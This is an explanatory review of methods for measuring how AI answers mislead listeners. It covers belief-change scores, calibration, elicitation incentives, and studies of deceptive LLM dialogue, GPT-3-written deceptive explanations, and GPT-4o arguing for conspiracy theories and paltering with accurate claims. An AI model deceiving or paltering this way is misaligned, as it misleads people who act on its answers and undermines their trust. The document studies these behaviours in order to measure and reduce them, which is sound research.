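# Measuring how misleading AI answers are through human and simulated listeners

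## Scoring an answer by what its listener comes to believe

People act on what they take from AI assistants' answers when they buy a car, switch insurance plans or keep taking a medicine. Researchers have mostly checked these answers by breaking them into separate claims and counting how many a reliable source supports. Another family of measures tests how an answer changes the reader's beliefs. The researcher finds out how likely the reader thought a statement was to be true, before and after seeing the answer, and compares both estimates with the truth. If the second estimate is further from the truth, the answer misled that reader, even if every sentence in it was true.

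The score does not depend on the assistant's intent. An assistant that leaves a reader worse informed through its own ignorance gets the same score as one that does so deliberately. Philosophers disagree over whether someone can deceive by accident, but scoring an answer by the beliefs it produces does not require settling that question.

### Speaker, message, listener, fact

Such a measure has four parts. A *speaker*, here the AI system, sends a *message* to a *listener*, who may be a person or a language model standing in for one. The listener has a belief before reading the message (the *prior*) and a belief after reading it (the *posterior*, or induced belief). The researcher compares both beliefs with the *fact*, or ground truth.

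Suppose a buyer asks an assistant whether a used car is sound. The assistant has on record that the car passed its inspection and that its gearbox has a fault, but it tells the buyer only that the car passed. The researcher then tests whether the buyer believes the true statement "it will need a costly repair within a year" (the scored proposition).

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) formalize this scheme for conversations between two language models in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house. The world is a list of *k* yes-or-no facts about the house, each with the value 1 or 0. The seller's message gives a value, correct or not, for some of these facts and omits the others. The buyer holds a belief about each fact and revises it as the conversation goes on. In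 the formal model, the buyer is naive and takes whatever the seller states to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small.

That rule covers only what the seller states. A buyer who followed only that rule would not change their view of the gearbox after the used-car reply, so the omission would do no harm. But Abdulhai and colleagues compute their scores by asking a separate language model what the listener now believes, and that model can draw conclusions from what the seller leaves out.

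### True sentences and false beliefs

People often draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out, usually with good reason. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), a paper on privacy policies, considers someone who reads an entire policy and finds no specific mention of biometric data. That reader may reasonably conclude that the company collects none. The conventions of conversation justify this conclusion, though logic alone does not. As the philosopher Paul Grice argued, listeners assume that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned anything that mattered. The buyer who asks "is it sound?" and hears "it passed inspection" reasons in the same way.

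A speaker can exploit this. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines *paltering* as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It distinguishes this from lying by commission, which requires a false statement, and lying by omission, where the deceiver only fails to correct or disclose something. One of its scenarios also involves a used car, which failed to start twice in the past year. Asked whether the car has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit, and a fact-checker would find both claims true.

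Language models slant true material when given a reason to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) used 160 scenarios, each with three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision. It had 12 model configurations summarise the facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once in a role with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to sign up. The summaries written in the role still included 98.85% of the favourable facts and 98.52% of the adverse ones. But favourable facts moved significantly nearer the start in 11 of the 12 configurations, and the wording shifted towards the institution's goal in all 12, so that an annual limit of $8,900 on a family's medical costs, for example, became "just $8,900".

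A count of included facts would hardly register the change. *JANUS* scores texts, so strictly it doesn't measure anyone's beliefs either. In a small check, Giannouris and colleagues had two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries while seeing the full evidence. Among the pairs with the highest distortion scores, the annotators picked the goal-driven summary as creating a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgements, against 14% among the lowest-scoring pairs. That is some reason to think the text scores track something readers would feel, though an annotator can see all six facts and a family sees only the summary. *RCMN* (2026), a classification scheme for misleading public messages, also assesses texts rather than beliefs. It defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, and someone still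 has to judge what the message encourages.

A false statement may also mislead nobody. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) presents an economic model in which a sender who wants the receiver to think highly of something faces separate costs for lying and for deception. The lying cost grows with the distance between the report and what the shared language literally prescribes, and the deception cost grows with the distance between the belief the report induces and the sender's own best estimate. If a firm's reports always run 10% high and everyone knows it, the reports are untrue but nobody is fooled, because a rational receiver subtracts the bias.

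Raising the lying cost brings reports closer to the literal standard but makes them less informative, because the sender then passes on the quirks of an imperfect language. Raising the deception cost makes reports more informative but also more biased, in a way the receiver can predict. Both results assume that the receiver knows the sender's incentives and corrects for the bias. Many people who consult a chatbot surely don't, which is a reason to measure their beliefs instead of deducing them.

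Listeners' measured beliefs do not always match what the text says. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants moved their belief in the direction opposite to the AI's actual stance in 19.3% of trials. Misreading seems to explain most of this, since the rate was 75% when participants had mistaken the AI's stance and 13% when they had not. Noise in participants' self-reports may explain some of the rest.

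In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, scores based on a listener's beliefs correlated more strongly with human judgments of deception than a count of falsehoods did. Twenty annotators rated 60 dialogues on a five-point scale of deceptiveness. The share of false utterances correlated with these ratings at 0.609, and the change in the listener's distance from the truth at 0.788. A third measure, which adds up how far beliefs moved in any direction, reached 0.738, but with only 60 dialogues the difference between the two belief measures could easily be chance. The annotators rated how deceptive a conversation looked and were not asked what they would have believed in the listener's place. The result therefore supports scoring deception by changes in belief, but leaves open whether the language model reported the right beliefs.

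### The misleadingness score

Write *y* for the fact, with 1 if the scored proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The *Brier loss* of a belief is its squared distance from *y*. The misleadingness score is the change in that loss from before the message to after it:

misleadingness = (posterior − *y*)² − (prior − *y*)²

A positive score means that the message misled the listener, a negative score means that it informed the listener, and zero means that it left the listener's error unchanged, as when the listener ignores a lie. Scores range from −1 to +1.

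Two buyers receive the used-car reply, and both start out thinking the chance of a costly repair is 0.40. One trusts the assistant and takes the passed inspection as good news about the whole car. The other notices that the assistant answered a question about the car's soundness by talking about an inspection, and starts to wonder why.

| Listener | Belief before | Belief after | Loss before | Loss after | Misleadingness score |
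|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.7225 | +0.3625 |
| Wary | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.11 |

The same true sentence misled one buyer and informed the other, so a score for how misleading an answer is must always refer to a particular listener.

A positive score on a single occasion does not prove that an answer was bad either. Suppose half of all cars of some type need a costly repair, and an honest assistant's reports move a listener from 0.50 to either 0.80 or 0.20. Suppose also that these beliefs are calibrated, so that four in five of the cars at 0.80 need the repair, and one in five of those at 0.20. In 80% of cases the listener moves towards the truth, for a score of 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21. In the other 20% the listener moves away from it, for a score of 0.64 − 0.25 = +0.39. The average is −0.09. Whenever the prior is right on average and the listener updates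 correctly on the message, the average score equals minus the variance of the posterior, so it cannot be above zero. Evidence against a speaker therefore has to come from averages over many cases, or from cases like the gearbox, where the speaker knew the relevant fact and withheld it.

### Why the distance is squared

Suppose a listener believes that a car has a 0.7 chance of needing a repair and has to state a probability *p*. If the penalty is the plain distance between *p* and the outcome (1 if the car needs a repair, 0 if not), the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This falls as *p* rises, so the listener does best by claiming certainty, with an expected penalty of 0.30 instead of 0.42 for the honest 0.7. With the squared distance, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest statement and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper*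 if no statement has a better expected score than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other statement has a worse one. The Brier loss, which uses the squared distance, is strictly proper.

The log score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the listener gave to what turned out to be true, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The trusting buyer, who gave a probability of 0.15 to a repair that did happen, scores ln 0.15 = −1.90. A buyer who had given it 0.01 would score −4.61, and the score has no lower limit.

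Abdulhai and colleagues use the plain distance, summed over all the facts and divided by the number of the speaker's utterances. In the used car example, which has one utterance, this gives +0.25 for the trusting buyer and −0.10 for the wary one. The plain and squared versions always agree in sign for a single proposition, but they can disagree over several. If two propositions are both true and a message moves a listener's belief from 0.5 to 0.9 on one and from 0.5 to 0.1 on the other, the plain total stays at 1.0 while the squared total rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The plain distance is also not a proper scoring rule. This matters less for a seller who knows every feature of the house, since certainty is then the right thing to convey. It would matter for a speaker that has only an estimate to pass on, because the plain distance favours answers that leave the listener certain of the more likely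 side.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

The misleadingness score applies to one message and one listener. Three other notions describe a whole collection of beliefs.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. If a listener gives 0.4 to each of 50 propositions, 20 of them should be true. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this to written answers by modeling a reader as a function that takes a question and a text and returns a probability for each possible answer. A language model is calibrated with respect to that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. Suppose an assistant writes "I am fairly sure" before claims that prove correct 60% of the time. The assistant is calibrated for a reader who takes the phrase to mean 0.6, but not for one who takes it to mean 0.9.

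*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch between how confident beliefs are and how often they come true. The researcher groups beliefs of similar confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its beliefs that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a listener holds ten beliefs at 0.9, of which 7 come true, and ten at 0.6, of which 6 come true. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. A lower ECE is better, but uninformative beliefs can also have a low ECE. If 30% of used cars need a costly repair, a buyer who says 0.3 about every car has an ECE of zero but cannot tell a good car from a bad one.

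*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a listener's beliefs separate true propositions from false ones, which that buyer's beliefs fail to do. It equals the chance that a randomly picked true proposition gets a higher belief than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting half. If a listener gives 0.8 and 0.4 to two true propositions and 0.5 and 0.1 to two false ones, the listener ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. The buyer who always says 0.3 gets 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC does not measure calibration, so halving every belief in the example leaves it at 0.75. The Brier loss reflects both calibration and the ability to separate true propositions from false ones.

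### Which listener, which propositions, which truth, which baseline

Anyone who reports a misleadingness score has made four choices, and the used car is enough to see how much hangs on them.

As the table showed, the choice of listener can reverse the sign of the score. Averaging over listeners doesn't remove the problem, because the average depends on the mix of listeners. With these two types of buyer, the reply misleads on average when more than about 23% of them are trusting. A researcher who recruits sceptical participants, or uses a sceptical language model as the listener, will find the assistant harmless.

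The choice of propositions to test matters as much. The reply correctly informs both buyers that the car passed its inspection, and a researcher who tested only what the assistant had said would miss their beliefs about the gearbox. Abdulhai and colleagues compare the listener's beliefs with the actual state of the world, while Bertomeu and Cheynel compare them with what the sender privately expected. These benchmarks differ whenever an honest speaker is wrong.

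The last choice is the baseline. The formula above compares the listener after the message with the same listener before it. *JANUS* instead uses the same model's neutral summary of the same facts, which isolates the effect of the assigned goal but would miss any tilt already in that summary. A third option is the answer the speaker could have given. Suppose that hearing about the gearbox as well as the inspection would have moved the wary buyer to 0.90, with a loss of 0.01. The assistant's actual reply left this buyer at 0.50, with a loss of 0.25. The score is −0.11 against the prior, so the buyer counts as informed, but +0.24 against the fuller answer, so the buyer counts as misled.

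## Measuring belief change in human listeners

The before-and-after beliefs in the misleadingness score are harder to measure in people than they appear from the formula, because people's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the message.

### The change that would have happened anyway

Suppose a researcher asks a group of people how likely a certain claim is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim is in fact true, and the average answer is 60. The group then reads an AI's answer on the subject, the researcher asks again, and the average is 48. It is tempting to conclude that the message cost 12 points. But the researcher also put the question twice to a second group, which read nothing in between, and that group's average went from 60 to 56. The effect of the message is the difference between the two changes:

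(48 − 60) − (56 − 60) = −12 − (−4) = −8

This works only if people are assigned to the groups at random. The groups are then alike on average, including in how their answers would drift, so the second group (the *control*) shows how the first group's answers would have changed without the message.

The same correction applies to the misleadingness score. If a listener's belief in a true claim goes from 0.60 to 0.48, their Brier loss rises from 0.16 to 0.270, so the score is +0.110. Drift alone, from 0.60 to 0.56, would give a score of +0.034, so the message accounts for the remaining +0.077. In a real study, the researcher has to score each person before averaging. If half the group ended at 0.96 and half at 0, the average belief would still be 0.48, but the average loss would be 0.50 rather than 0.270.

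The researcher could also skip the first question and compare only the final answers, 48 against 56, which again gives −8. This prevents people's first answers from influencing their final ones, but the estimate is usually noisier because people start from very different beliefs. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 and each group has 100 people, the standard error of the effect is about 3.5 points. Asking both questions reduces it to about 2.2 if the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8. Asking twice gives the more precise estimate whenever that correlation is above 0.5.

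Researchers also have to decide what the control group reads. The simplest option is nothing. A neutral text or a chat about something else controls for time, fatigue and goodwill towards the AI. A human-written message on the same subject lets researchers test whether the AI changes beliefs more than what people could have read elsewhere. An effect of −8 compared with reading nothing might shrink to −1 compared with a newspaper column making the same case, which would suggest that the effect came more from the argument than from the AI.

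### Scales

The Brier loss can be computed directly from a stated probability. A rating on a 0 to 100 slider may not be a probability, because its meaning depends on the labels. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used a slider labelled "Definitely false" at 0, "Uncertain" at 50 and "Definitely true" at 100. A participant who chose 50 may think the evidence is evenly balanced, or may never have thought about the matter.

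Other studies use a few ordered labels, known as a *Likert scale*. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) combined the two formats in a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). Changes on such a scale are easy to report, but a misleadingness score needs a probability. The obvious conversion, (rating − 1)/4, turns "Probably True" into 0.75, whether or not the participant meant that probability.

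In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, the experimenters blocked the midpoint of a 0–100 slider so that everyone had to take a side. They recorded a *belief switch* when a participant crossed the middle, and a *belief shift* as the distance moved towards the AI's position. An undecided person who goes from 51 to 49 has switched after a shift of only 2 points, while someone who falls from 95 to 55 has shifted 40 points without switching. Studies that record only whether people accept an AI's answer also miss changes like the second one.

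### Paying for accuracy

People may answer carelessly when nothing depends on the answer, so economists often pay them according to a proper scoring rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether such payments make people report their beliefs honestly.

They used the binarized scoring rule, which turns the Brier loss into a chance of winning a fixed prize. A participant states a probability *q* that the urn in play is the red one. The chance of winning $8 is then 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn is red and 1 − *q*² if it is blue. With only one prize to win, a dislike of risk gives no reason to shade the answer. The experimenters also removed any doubt about the right answer by telling participants the probability beforehand. For a red urn with a known chance of 0.8, the options look like this:

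| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest 0.8 is best. But shading it to 0.7 costs only one percentage point overall and makes the unlucky case much less painful.

Many participants seem to have found that attractive. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. When the screen displayed the chances of winning for every position of the slider, 41.5% of reports differed from the probability the students had just read. When the experimenters said only that honest reporting gave the best chance of the prize, 21.7% did. False reports in the first version tended towards the middle of the scale. For probabilities other than one half, 53.7% of them lay between the true value and one half, and 32.6% between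 the true value and the nearer end of the scale. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5%.

This bias makes strong effects look weaker in a misleadingness score. If a message moves a listener's belief in a true claim from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is −0.24, but if the listener reports 0.8 instead of 0.9, it is −0.21. The bias can also change a study's conclusion. When Danz and colleagues repeated a known experiment on gender and competition, they found men more overconfident than women if participants did not see the payment details, and no such gap if they did. The problem goes beyond one scoring rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that the incentives in the most popular elicitation methods discourage truthful reports.

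Danz and colleagues' results still favour paying participants for accuracy, telling them that honesty pays best, and giving the payment formula only to those who ask. One of the 60 participants in the version without payment details asked for it. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which paid elicitation outperformed unpaid elicitation.

### Anchors, hints and selection

People who answer the same question twice can be influenced by their first answer to give a similar second one. Danry and colleagues started the second slider at the participant's first rating, so anyone who didn't move it reported no change. In the experiment on detail and confidence, a mark on the scale reminded participants of their earlier belief, and 22.1% of trials ended with no change. Some of those participants surely kept the same belief, while others may just have left the slider alone. Researchers can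 check whether the first answer affects the second by asking the first question of only a random half of participants and comparing the two halves' final answers.

*Demand effects*, by contrast, can inflate measured belief change. Participants who guess what a study is about may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and asking "Would you like to revise your estimate?" right after an AI's verdict suggests that they should. A control group that reads nothing does not solve this, because it has no verdict to go along with. A better test compares weak and strong arguments for the same conclusion. If participants are only trying to please the researcher, both should shift their estimates by about the same amount.

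*Regression to the mean* arises when researchers select participants by a noisy first answer. Suppose a study admits only people who rate their belief in a theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. Someone whose settled belief is 20 may carelessly drag the slider to 30, be admitted, and answer 20 the next time, which looks like 10 points of persuasion. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, but it makes the shift the same on average in every group, so it cancels out when researchers compare groups.

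To find out how long an effect lasts, the researcher has to question both groups again weeks later. If the message group in the worked example were at 53 after a month and the control group at 57, half of the effect would remain. This follow-up raises an ethical problem when an experiment misleads people on purpose. Straight after the second rating, Costello and colleagues corrected the participants they had steered towards a conspiracy theory, using a new chat that rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. The correction protected the participants but prevented the researchers from learning how long the false belief would have lasted. Danry and colleagues and the detail-and-confidence experiment also stopped measuring within the session, so all the effects below were measured within minutes of exposure.

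### What a false explanation adds

Danry and colleagues tested whether a false explanation does more harm than a false verdict alone. They recruited 589 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel whose members may not resemble an assistant's users. Each participant rated 20 news headlines, saw feedback from an AI after each one, and could then revise the rating. The feedback was honest about half the time. For 289 participants it was only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the other 300 also received a reason.

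The researchers generated explanations by prompting GPT-3 to complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for each headline. For a true headline about Joe Biden visiting American troops in Poland, the deceptive explanation was that he had only visited troops in Germany. The researchers checked the explanations by hand and kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

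A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones, with regression coefficients of 0.71 and −1.72 on the 1-to-5 scale. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 (8% of the scale's length) and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Because participants were randomly assigned to see explanations, these additional changes are due to the explanations.

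Explanations whose reasons did not support the verdict were less effective at promoting false headlines (a coefficient of −0.35), but this flaw made no significant difference for true ones. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected than others.

An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), covered 1,192 people and added a set of trivia statements. Headline ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate after deceptive explanations than with "no feedback", which here means the participants' own first ratings, not those of a separate group that answered twice without help. The 14 points therefore correspond to the −12 of the worked example, not the −8. Ratings probably drifted little on their own, since participants gave the second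 rating almost immediately after the first, on a slider that started at their first rating. The F value printed beside the result, −36, must be an error because F values can't be negative.

The finding did not clearly extend to trivia, where false verdicts also moved beliefs but explanations had no significant additional effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading when little is at stake. The measure also depends on a correct answer key, and one of their sample items has the wrong answer. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and counts the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who believed that explanation would have moved towards the truth but been scored as misled.

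The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, is based on the absolute size of the change in rating. By that measure, deceptive explanations moved people further than honest ones, by 0.40 for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can rise by only one point after an honest explanation, and can fall by three after a deceptive one. So when people start out mostly right, deceptive explanations can change their ratings more even if the arguments are no better.

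### Detail and tone

An answer's tone and level of detail can also change beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 American participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, each before and after an AI response. Every participant saw every combination of two levels of detail and three tones. A sparse response had one fact and one citation, and a detailed one had at least two of each plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), while the content stayed the same.

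Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Detailed responses moved beliefs about 3.7 points further than sparse ones. They also roughly doubled the odds that a participant would change sides, as did neutral responses compared with hedged ones. Emphatic responses did not significantly raise those odds compared with hedged ones. Participants rated the AI's influence on them almost equally for neutral and emphatic responses, at 63 and 62 out of 100.

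The comparisons between tones are sound without a control group because any drift affects all the tones alike, but the overall averages need more care. In the opinion task, the AI took the participant's side in half the trials and the opposite side in the other half, so drift towards the middle of the scale cancels out and the average shift of 10.9 points is a fair estimate of persuasion. In the factual task, the AI was always right, so participants who would have corrected themselves on second thoughts count as persuaded. This may explain part of the larger shift of 15.4 points. The researchers also dropped ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was never wrong, this rule tends to remove people who disregarded it.

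In the factual task, the share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, so the persuasion informed people. The same detail and tone would presumably also make a false answer more persuasive, but this experiment didn't test any. The opinions have no truth value, so a shift in them doesn't show whether people were informed or misled.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

In three experiments by Costello and colleagues, 2,724 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model checked that they were unsure, and the analysis included only people who rated the theory's truth between 25 and 75 on a slider. Each participant then talked with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages, and afterwards they rated the theory again on the same slider.

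The first experiment (1,092 people) used a version of the model with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The second experiment (814 people) used the standard model, and its safeguards made little difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

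The paper concludes that the model is as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, but this conclusion needs a control group that chatted about something else, and there was none. The 25.8-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment is reliable, because any drift in belief common to both groups cancels out. But drift does affect how much of the gap comes from promoting and how much from debunking. If belief would have fallen by 4 points anyway, as in the worked example, the model raised it by 17.7 points and lowered it by only 8.1. If belief would have risen by 4 points, the model raised it by 9.7 and lowered it by 16.1. The two effects are equal only if there was hardly any drift.

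Averages also hide a difference in how many people changed their beliefs by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction, against 8% in the other group. The authors suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing such large changes. The scale may explain part of the difference, because a person who starts at 55 can fall by 55 points but rise by only 45.

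In the third experiment (818 people), the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but arguing for the theory now raised it by only 4.8. In about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model made no real attempt to argue for it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did try, it still moved belief about 3 points less than debunking did in comparable conversations. This is evidence against demand effects as the whole explanation, because participants could see which side the AI was on just as well as before, yet their beliefs moved less when its case was weaker.

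The instruction did not stop the model from paltering, which means misleading people with accurate claims. A second AI system with internet access checked the claims and rated their accuracy at 90 out of 100 on average when the model argued for a theory and 91 when it argued against one. Checking each claim would therefore hardly distinguish the two sets of conversations, even though one increased belief in the conspiracy theory and the other reduced it. Even in the first experiment, belief rose by 13.4 points in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, almost the same as the overall average.

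### Movement, error and apparent deceptiveness

These experiments involve three quantities that are easy to confuse. Movement is the change in a listener's belief, regardless of the truth. The misleadingness score tracks error, which researchers can compute only if they know the truth. Rated deceptiveness is a person's opinion of how deceptive the text or speaker is. Researchers can collect it from listeners or outside readers without measuring anyone's beliefs.

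The first conspiracy experiment shows how far they can diverge. The scores in the second row of the table assume that the theory is false, although some conspiracy theories are true, and that the listener starts at a belief of 0.55 and shifts by the group's average change.

| | Model argues for the theory | Model argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (points) | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Misleadingness score | +0.17 | −0.12 |
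| Rated strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Rated bias of the AI (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The two models changed listeners' beliefs by similar amounts, but one misled its listeners and the other informed them. The listeners' ratings do not show which model was misleading. Listeners rated the two about equally biased, with a difference that could easily be chance, and rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger. Their general trust in AI also rose more after talking to the misleading model, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 for the other model.

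Bias is not quite the same as deceptiveness, and a direct question about deception might have produced a larger difference. Still, the result fits poorly with the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which ratings of deceptiveness followed changes in belief fairly closely. Their raters were outsiders reading someone else's conversation, whereas Costello and colleagues asked the people whose beliefs had just changed. Someone who has come to accept a false claim has little reason to think the speaker unfair, so a successful deceiver would get low deceptiveness ratings from listeners, as an honest speaker would.

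## Overreliance: accepting answers that are wrong

Most studies of people working with AI systems record what people do with an answer, not what they believe. People may adopt the answer, reject it in favour of their own judgement or a web search, or act on it, for example by stopping a medicine on a chatbot's advice. This behaviour is called *reliance*. It is easier to observe than a belief reported as a probability on a slider, and it is closer to the harm, since a false belief usually does little damage if nobody acts on it. But it shows only that a listener was convinced enough to go along with the answer, not how convinced they were.

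### Four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and a listener accepts or rejects it.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Listener accepts | Justified acceptance | Overreliance |
| Listener rejects | Underreliance | Justified rejection |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the listener accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the listener rejects. *Recall* is the share of right answers that the listener accepts, or one minus the underreliance rate. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right.

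A listener who grows warier will accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, without getting any better at telling them apart. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates wariness from the ability to discriminate. It assumes that each answer gives the listener some impression of how trustworthy it is. The impressions from right answers and from wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and the listener accepts every answer above some cut-off. The sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations:

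d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the curve below it. A d′ of zero means the listener accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Moving the cut-off changes both shares but leaves d′ the same.

### A hundred answers

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, but word their answers differently.

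| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 65 | 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 25 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 72% |
| Overreliance | 83% | 27% |
| Underreliance | 7% | 29% |
| Precision | 72% | 86% |
| Recall | 93% | 71% |
| d′ | 0.50 | 1.19 |

Listeners make nearly the same share of correct decisions with either assistant, but A's listeners are correct only 70% of the time, no better than if they accepted every answer. B's listeners are more cautious and also better at spotting errors. If they lowered their cut-off until they accepted 93% of the right answers, as A's listeners do, their d′ of 1.19 implies that they would accept about 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 83% for A's listeners.

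Which assistant serves people better depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer. If accepting a right answer earns one point, accepting a wrong one loses one point and rejecting any answer earns nothing, A's listeners score 40 and B's score 42. If accepting a wrong answer loses three points instead, A's listeners score −10 and B's score 26.

Measures of overreliance also differ in their denominators. A's listeners accept 83% of the wrong answers, 28% of the answers they accept are wrong, and 25% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. A paper could call any of these figures overreliance. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, also depends on the assistant's accuracy. If A's listeners accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an assistant that was right 95% of the time, precision would rise from 72% to about 95%, but they would still accept 83%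 of its errors.

### What listeners can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence and its listeners' confidence. In the study, 301 Americans each received 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, together with a model's answer and usually its explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to its possible outputs.

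The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the default explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3 if the two-bell-curve assumption holds. On the exam questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. The question set may exaggerate this, because the researchers spread it evenly over levels of model confidence, and the models got only about half of the exam questions right. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now several generations old, so these error rates are out of date, though the way listeners read an explanation has probably changed less.

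In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Listeners were least confident in answers that came with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised listeners' confidence, but didn't help them tell which answers were right. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of certainty.

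The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to agree. Listeners' confidence became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most listeners lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. They followed the model in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

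Explanations seem to affect reliance much as length does. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* describes an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as if listeners had lowered their cut-off for accepting an answer. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies, perhaps because both gave them something to check.

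### Hedged, confident and plain wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied hedging with 404 American crowdworkers, after excluding 38% of responses for poor quality. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web freely. One group had no AI. The others saw eight answers from a fictional search engine, four right and four wrong, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. For two of these groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

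| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Reported using their own web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because overreliance on wrong answers fell, though some overreliance remained.

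The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Participants in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges probably made them warier of the whole system. That wariness helps when half of the answers are wrong, but with an assistant that is nearly always right, the same random hedging would mostly produce underreliance.

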